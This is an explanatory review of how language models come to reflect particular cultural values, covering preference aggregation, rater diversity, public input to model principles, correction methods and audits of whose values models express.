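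Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers *x*, *y*, *z*, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. Since 60% of raters prefer *x* to each alternative, its average score is 0.6. Only 40% prefer *y* to *x*, but all of them prefer *y* to *z*, so *y* averages 0.7 and wins. Most raters think *x* is the best answer, and it would have won without *z* on the list. The winner may be a reasonable compromise, but the developers probably never decided to use a rule that selects it.

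The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority pretended to like *z* more than *y*, the score of *y* would fall to 0.4 and *x* would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that methods for including more diverse views change who votes but do not by themselves fix the voting rule's problems.

Comparisons also show which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives advice on applying to American colleges. Most of its customers are well off and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the advice for most customers but greatly harms poorer students, who may not learn how they could afford college.

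### Widening the pool of raters

An influential preference dataset Anthropic released in 2022 contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from only 115 people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to include many more countries. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They chose their own topics and scored the answers without instructions about what counted as good.

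The ranking of the models depended on who scored them. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. But rankings also differed noticeably between random samples of 100 people, so chance may explain part of these regional differences.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, the American sample as a whole tended to like the model less than when 100 people from the full sample chose. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction in the whole sample rose, but non-white participants were worse off, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed. Even the most popular model was the first choice of at most 45% of the Americans who saw it beside three others.

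The 2023 models are long out of date, but the effect of who chooses is still relevant. The pool was also less global than its 75 countries suggest, because everyone spoke English and participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Recruiting more varied raters does not help if all the answers they see are alike. Someone who wants a condolence message to mention faith cannot express this preference if every option is secular. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how common this problem is. They asked 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, they leaned almost entirely towards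 secular values and personal autonomy. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

Developers usually collect preference data by having a model write several answers independently. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four such answers contained none that favoured tradition, or none that put economic and physical security first. Zhang and colleagues got more varied sets by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer favouring security from 30% to 53%.

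Training on the more varied answers worked much better. Models trained towards a particular value beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from roughly half with the usual answers. A language model both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a value easier to learn, but not that real users would be happier with the trained model.

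Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median rater made 67 comparisons, so researchers can check whether the same people consistently prefer the same kind of answer. That would help them tell whether a 50% split reflects a divided population or an undecided one. The dataset still has no raters from Africa or East Asia. In part of it, raters are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

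### Public input to written principles

Companies have also asked the public to help write the principles their models follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that this reduced bias on nine social dimensions of a standard test and hardly changed the model's scores for general knowledge. *OpenAI x DFT* describes another trial, which OpenAI funded, with 500 people sampled to represent the United States. It covered divisive topics, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who wants advice about abortion. Both projects broadened participation beyond company staff, but only to Americans.

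OpenAI later consulted people in more countries about its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained why. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

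OpenAI adopted some of the changes that arose from these disagreements, postponed others and rejected the rest. One adopted change concerned political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The participants therefore influenced the principles, but OpenAI decided which of their views to act on and did not ask them whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

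The 80% figure is only weak evidence that the Model Spec suits people around the world. All participants could read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from human preference data, which may partly explain why it agreed with participants. A particular country or religious group could also have disagreed much more often than the average.

Participants in the study also rated and wrote criteria for good answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides these criteria in two versions. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including some that conflict. The core version has at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

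One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. In the full version, some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, and others wanted no religious or moral commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version drops both requests and asks for a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies, and a mention of how polygyny affects gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

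A follow-up with 982 people tested whether the criteria could predict preferences for new answers. The short and long lists did about equally well. Both predicted which answer an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, and matched the group's combined ranking of two answers about 75% of the time. However, these results would hardly change if the short list had left out a view that few participants held.

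### Correcting a model's values

Developers can try to correct a narrow set of values in several ways:

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting raters | Comparisons from under-represented groups count for more | One reward still hides disagreement |
| Training on survey data | Developers turn survey answers into training examples for a country or group | Better results for one population can mean worse results for another |
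| Personas | An unchanged model answers as several kinds of people, and a program combines the answers | The model may know little about those people |
| Keeping the spread | The reward model estimates a range of rewards for each answer | Someone still has to decide which answer to give |

Of these remedies, reweighting takes the fewest resources. In the earlier example, each comparison from group B would need nine times the weight of one from group A to make the groups count equally. This is poststratification applied to raters, so it cannot supply the views of people who are missing from the data. Developers also have to choose whether to count every person or every country equally.

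#### Training on survey data

National surveys reach many people who would never work as raters. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used a large survey of values to create preference data for 20 countries. They chose 100 respondents from each country to match its mix of sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's answers about how people should live into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the person would probably favour and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 examples.

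Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of a small language model for each of five countries. They tested the versions on 900 new dilemmas, using a different study of national cultures as the standard. The average error fell by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%.

People in three of the countries also judged whether the trained or the original model's answers were more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's answers 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The Brazilian result could be due to chance. The researchers had selected the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker for ordinary questions.

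But the five trained versions remained very similar, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the real countries. Much of the improvement could therefore come from all five versions shifting in the same direction. A different training method kept 30%, which suggests that the data contain differences the first method did not capture.

Training a model for one population can also make it worse for another. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked models to answer as 63 kinds of people, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, and rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. The researchers measured how far each model's answers would have to move along the scale to match those of real survey respondents.

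They then trained Bielik, a Polish model, on the five groups it represented worst, all of them American. The 1,180 training examples came from these groups' answers to questions that were not about religion. The error fell by 16.8% on average for the five groups but rose by 50.2% for Chinese groups, and the five worst-represented groups were now all Chinese. The training had made the model's answers for most groups more religious, which brought them closer to the Americans' real answers but further from those of the much more secular Chinese respondents.

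The same method backfired on Qwen, a smaller Chinese model: training it on five Chinese groups made its answers worse for four of them. The study used a single survey question and two fairly small models, so the size of these effects may not generalize. It still shows why developers should check every population after a correction. The average change across all the untargeted groups was small for both models, which would have hidden the harm to Chinese groups.

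#### Combining personas

In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to correct models without training them. For each country, they used survey data to describe a young, a middle-aged and an older person, plus a national average. The model judged a Moral Machine dilemma as each of these four personas, and a program combined the answers. The program then ran two separate searches for a small further adjustment and applied less of it when their results differed, which happened more often when the personas disagreed. It also pulled each decision towards the average of earlier decisions for the same country.

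Dao-Sy and colleagues tested seven models on 20 countries. Their method reduced the distance between the models' preferences and those of each country's Moral Machine players by 10% to 24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest. Most of the gain came from averaging the personas and using earlier decisions. Removing the adjustment that depended on disagreement slightly reduced the average error for all seven models.

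The method also seems to use little information about the particular country. When the researchers gave two models the wrong country's profile, the error rose by at most about 0.02, compared with a total error of about 0.4. Part of the improvement may come from making the model's choices less extreme, which lowers the measured error. Because Moral Machine players were volunteers, a model could match them perfectly and still misrepresent most people in their countries.

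#### Keeping the spread

None of these corrections preserves disagreement within a country. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that estimate a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. With equal numbers of raters from groups A and B, such a model would ideally estimate a reward gap of about 1.39 for half of them and −1.39 for the other half, rather than zero for everyone.

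They tested the idea on data from raters, some of whom were told to prefer helpful answers and others to prefer answers that refused harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without knowing which instructions each rater had followed. Judging each answer by the low end of its range of scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safety rules. Cultural disagreement may be harder to detect, since it need not come from two clear sets of instructions.

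A chatbot that has information about how opinions are spread across a population could present several views, let users choose a perspective, or give each answer as often as people in the population favour it. The last option suits a simulated opinion poll but makes little sense for personal advice, because the woman with the job offer would get opposite recommendations depending on chance. The chatbot would help her more by explaining both views and asking what matters most to her.

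### Should a model follow a country's majority?

A serious objection to cultural alignment is that matching a country's majority can entrench its injustices. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately kept every view in their survey data. If a respondent thought that men should have more right to a job than women, the language models wrote examples defending that position. As the earlier calculation showed, if 74% of a country's respondents held this view, training could make a chatbot defend it almost every time, including to women looking for work.

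A model's existing values also come from particular people, and most users had no say in choosing them, so leaving the model alone is not neutral. Agarwal and colleagues found that their training hardly changed the models' views on gender equality, and suggest that earlier safety training may have made those views harder to change. If so, developers had already set a moral limit, which may well be a good one but which they still owe users a justification for.

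Dao-Sy and colleagues reply to the objection by distinguishing alignment from legitimacy. Their method is meant to help a model report what a population thinks, and they do not claim that the majority's view should govern a decision. They advise developers to prefer a user's own stated values, never to infer those values from nationality, and to send high-stakes decisions to experts.

This is a good answer when someone asks what people in Senegal think about polygyny. It is less complete when someone asks for advice, because almost any recommendation favours some values over others. Developers then need moral limits that do not depend on a local majority, and they have to defend those limits by argument. Within those limits, a chatbot can be guided by the values of the person it is advising. If a woman says she wants to work, that is better evidence of her values than her country's average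 survey answer.

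## Measuring whose values a language model expresses

To find out whether a model needs correcting, or whether a correction has worked, developers have to measure whose values its answers reflect. Researchers usually audit a model by asking it survey questions that people in many countries have already answered, then calculating which country's average answers are closest to the model's.

Many audits use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which condenses the answers to ten questions into two scores. One score runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional values, which stress religion, authority and family, to secular ones. If a model's scores are (*x*₁, *y*₁) and a country's are (*x*₂, *y*₂), the distance between them is

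√((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²).

The map loses detail, because different sets of ten answers can produce the same two scores. The nearest country may also be a poor match.

### The first audits

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely the answers of OpenAI's GPT followed the average human answers in each of 65 nations, using data from 94,278 people. The match weakened as cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had distance data. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, but on some of the main patterns in the data it was an outlier among all the human populations.

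In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed OpenAI models on the cultural map with 107 countries and territories. They later added GPT-4o, released in 2024. All the models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as an average person from a named country, the average distance between its answers and that country's real answers fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell to 0.36 for Jordan but rose to 2.43 for Finland, so the model's default answers were closer to Finland's than the answers it gave as an average Finn.

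### Newer models and named countries

Asking a model questions in the local language does not solve the WEIRD problem. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, an older model, whether acts such as abortion and tax fraud can be justified, using the languages in which each country had been surveyed. The answers varied between languages but still matched WEIRD countries best. On personal matters such as divorce and abortion, the answers clustered in the range typical of those countries. On bribery and tax fraud, they were harsher than people's answers in almost every country.

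Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four newer models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured the gap between a model's answer and a country's answers from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The results for GPT-5.4 show how much depends on the request:

| Request to GPT-5.4 | Average gap without it | Average gap with it |
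|---|---|---|
| Answer in the country's language | 0.337 | 0.341 |
| Answer a user from the country | 0.343 | 0.336 |
| Answer as a person from the country | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| Predict how a person from the country would answer | 0.343 | 0.270 |

Prediction also worked best for two of the other three models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little from any of the requests. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer and people within a population disagree. If 62% of people in a country answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, a model that answers "yes" still has a gap of 0.38.

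In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested the newest models in these audits: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. The researchers asked each model what share of people in each of 40 countries would choose each survey answer, and compared the estimates with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. The models generally placed countries near their latest surveyed positions, but lagged by several years. They captured only part of the change over two decades and rarely reproduced reversals, in which a country's values shifted one way and then back. The evidence on reversals is thin because only seven of the 40 countries had a possible reversal.

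Accurately predicting a country's opinions shows that a model has information about that country, but its advice need not reflect that information. A model could predict Jordanian opinion perfectly and still give a Jordanian user the same advice it gives a Finnish user.

### Advice on personal dilemmas

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) directly tested the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on ten personal dilemmas. In one dilemma, the user's family is planning a marriage to someone for whom the user feels nothing. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. The prompts represented users from ten countries through the language, a sentence such as "I am from India", or both. The models produced 840 responses in total.

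Two other language models rated each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted a benchmark for the user's country. The benchmark was the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same 1-to-5 range. A positive result was supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than local values.

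The average gap was +0.76. It was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and negative only for Japan (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata concluded that the models favour Western individualism in most places but rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as collectivist.

The benchmarks are too flawed to support these conclusions. For eight of the ten dilemmas, the question numbers in the audit do not match the subjects it gives for them. The audit uses Question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce, but in the World Values Survey questionnaire that question is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The questions it labels as authority, gender roles and obedience are about confidence in the government, confidence in universities, and whether men make better business executives than women, respectively. The data suggest that the numbers are not misprints. On the "authority" question, China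 has the most collectivist score and Mexico the most individualist, which fits trust in government better than deference to parents or managers.

The conversion to a 1-to-5 range causes another problem. Japan's benchmark is 5.00 on four dilemmas, so no advice on them could count as more individualist than Japanese values. A national average can reach the end of the original survey scale only if every respondent chooses the same extreme answer. The benchmarks therefore probably show where a country ranks among national averages, whereas the advice ratings describe how individualist a response is, so subtracting one from the other mixes two scales.

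The last column below, calculated from the audit's data, shows what the gap would have been if users in every country had received equally individualist advice, at the overall average of 3.81.

| Country | Average advice | Average benchmark | Reported gap | Gap with identical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 | +1.76 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 | +1.59 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 | −0.30 |

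The advice for Nigeria and Japan differed by 0.23 points, while the benchmarks differed by 2.06, so about 90% of the contrast between the two countries comes from the benchmarks. The result for Japan would have been negative even if the models had ignored where users came from.

The advice ratings are more useful on their own. The advice leaned towards individualism overall, but it was clearly more balanced for India than for any other country. However, the dilemmas may encourage individualist advice, because the user has usually said what they want ("I do not want to give up my career") and the family stands in the way. A sympathetic relative in Lagos might also tell the user to keep the job. A better test would compare the model's advice with advice from people in each country on the same dilemmas, scored by human raters who do not know which advice came from a model.

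### Moral Machine dilemmas in 107 languages

MultiTP compares models and people on the same task. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote 460 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, machine-translated them into 107 languages, and put them to 19 models. For each of six preferences, such as sparing the young, they recorded how often a model chose the option that fit it. They measured the distance between the model's six figures and those of the Moral Machine's human players. This distance can range from 0 to √6, or about 2.45.

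Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, had a distance below 0.6. But this measure also penalizes a model for being consistent. Suppose that 75% of people favour one side on each of the six preferences, and that a model always sides with the majority. Its distance from them is

√(6 × 0.25²) ≈ 0.61,

so it would miss the 0.6 mark without once disagreeing with most people. GPT-4o Mini scored badly largely because its choices were so one-sided. Jin and colleagues also set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which can turn a slight preference into an absolute one.

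Most models matched human answers no worse in languages with fewer speakers. The best one, Llama 3.1 70B, had a distance from human answers of 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. This is mildly reassuring, but the human data are by country and the model data are by language, so the researchers had to match them using the number of speakers. The models are also old now, and the human players were volunteers.

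Describing a country's values in the prompt may not help much on this task. Dao-Sy and colleagues, who used the same dilemmas, found that adding a paragraph of this kind barely changed a model's choices.

#### The language of reasoning

The MultiTP prompts ended mid-sentence, and the model had to complete the sentence with a choice, which left no room for reasoning. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and it need not be in the same language as the question. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the two languages separately. They gave nine models everyday moral conflicts in English or Chinese and told them to reason in English or Chinese. The models had to decide whether the narrator was in the wrong.

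Across 847 stories from Reddit, changing the language a model reasoned in shifted the share of storytellers it condemned by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. The results were almost the same for a set of Chinese stories. Most models were more lenient when both languages were Chinese than when both were English, but the moral considerations that influenced their verdicts kept much the same order of importance.

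When Li and colleagues instructed the model to reason in Chinese, they also told it it was a native Chinese speaker, so some of the effect could come from playing a role. The reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long. They tested only this pair of languages, and the written reasoning may not reflect everything that determines a model's answer. Still, an audit that translates the questions and lets the model reason in English could miss much of the difference that users would see.

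### How much of the result is noise

A model can give different answers when researchers repeat a question or reword it slightly. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this instability in 12 models with the ten questions of the cultural map. They asked each question ten times with the same prompt, and then in 30 wordings that combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. For each model and question, they calculated

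noise-to-signal ratio = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / *s*₃,

where *s*₁ is the standard deviation of the model's answers across repeats, *s*₂ is the standard deviation across wordings, and *s*₃ is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs (42%). GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one, though Claude's ratios are probably too low because its repeated answers never varied under the test's settings. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, which was the largest shift and about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under neutral wording. One small Qwen model moved by only 0.1.

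Even so, all ten models that could be placed on the map were in its self-expressive half under neutral wording, and their average position was close to the one Tao and colleagues found for GPT models. The Western tilt therefore holds up under this test, but a model's exact position is often unreliable. The difference between GPT-4o's distance from Finland (0.20) and from Andorra (0.21) is too small to matter.

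Most audits are meant to find out whether a model resembles one country more than another. The ratio is a poor guide to this because its "signal" is the spread between models, not the spread between countries. Suppose that every model rates the acceptability of divorce between 8 and 10 out of 10, while national averages range from 2 to 9. The models hardly differ, so the ratio could easily be above 1, yet they are all far from the countries at the low end. Dividing the noise by the spread between countries would give a ratio suited to these audits.

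The ratio also makes the noise look large because it adds the two parts. If *s*₁ is 0.3, *s*₂ is 0.9 and *s*₃ is 1, the ratio is 1.2. If the two kinds of noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.9²), or about 0.95, which would pass. An average over many wordings also varies less than a single answer, but averaging does not remove an effect of tone if every wording has the same tone.

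Refusals are harder to handle. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, so it could not be placed on the map. Answers to these questions are among those that best distinguish societies, and audits may lose them as developers train models to avoid contested subjects.

Comparing models and countries on one map is questionable even without noise. *GYROval* (2026), a 225-item test of value orientation in English and Russian, declines to do it because the units differ. Its model scores are shares of responses, while the country scores come from a statistical analysis of survey answers. The paper also notes that the index behind the country scores lacks measurement invariance across cultural regions, which makes even comparisons between countries uncertain.

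### From survey answers to conduct

People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some of their behavior. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of language models, which may arrive at their answers very differently. For example, a model that rates obedience as unimportant might still tell an employee to do as the manager says.

Tests so far suggest that the values a language model reports are only weakly linked to the actions it chooses. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each possible action expresses a different value. Ten models from different countries chose almost identical mixes of values, but the values they reported in a questionnaire corresponded only weakly to those behind their chosen actions. The same was true of the human participants.

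Choosing an action from a list is not the same as giving advice. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that models' forced choices can differ from what they write freely. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of the gap between values and actions because they use multiple-choice questions and prompts that mention values, so they cannot show how models behave in open conversation.

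Real conversations would be the best evidence. Jeripity Venkata describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic analysed about 308,000 of them and found that its model Claude often emphasized personal autonomy. Such a study can show which values appear in a model's answers, but cannot by itself show that they conflict with the users' own. Someone who asks for help leaving a family business may want an answer that stresses autonomy, wherever they live. Researchers could ask consenting users whether the advice took account of what mattered to them, and compare the replies across countries and among groups within each country.

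Narrow tests are also risky because a model may resemble a country on some issues and not on others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) identify three assumptions that audits rarely check: that a model that resembles a culture on some issues will resemble it on others, that results do not depend on the design of the test, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, none of these assumptions held for the five leading models that Khan and colleagues tested.

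### What a national average conceals

A country's average answer may be one that almost nobody there would give. If half of a country's people rate the acceptability of abortion at 1 out of 10 and the other half at 10, the average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 or 6 would seem to match the country almost perfectly, though no one there holds that view. Reporting the match separately by age, religion and education would reveal some of these failures. It would also show whether a model that seems close to Finland is mostly close to young, secular Finns.

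Moving a model's answers closer to a country's average does not always improve them, because the majority's view may be unjust. Treating every difference from that average as an error is therefore a moral choice. For this reason, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, compared models' answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters as well as with WEIRD countries.

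### Why resemblance does not reveal the cause

A model's answers could lean Western because of its training text, the people who rated its answers, its developer's written principles, or the test itself. The audits cannot separate these causes. In *Which Humans?*, the model's resemblance to a nation correlated at 0.85 with the United Nations index of human development, more strongly than with cultural closeness to the United States. Rich, well-educated countries also tend to produce more online text, so the pattern is consistent with many explanations.

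Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text is the main cause, because Chinese-made Qwen models also landed in the self-expressive half of the map. But developers in China may also train on a lot of English text, and the researchers asked every question in English. Their other example, a model trained further on Arabic, refused too many questions to be placed on the map.

GPT-3.5 gave more secular answers than GPT-3, and Tao and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have contributed. But OpenAI also changed other things between the two models, so the comparison is weak evidence for the effect of the ratings. A convincing test would train copies of one model on ratings from different populations, then put the same questions to every copy in several languages. If the copies gave different answers, the raters would be the likely cause. If all of them kept the same Western tilt,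 researchers would have reason to examine the earlier training text or the questions.
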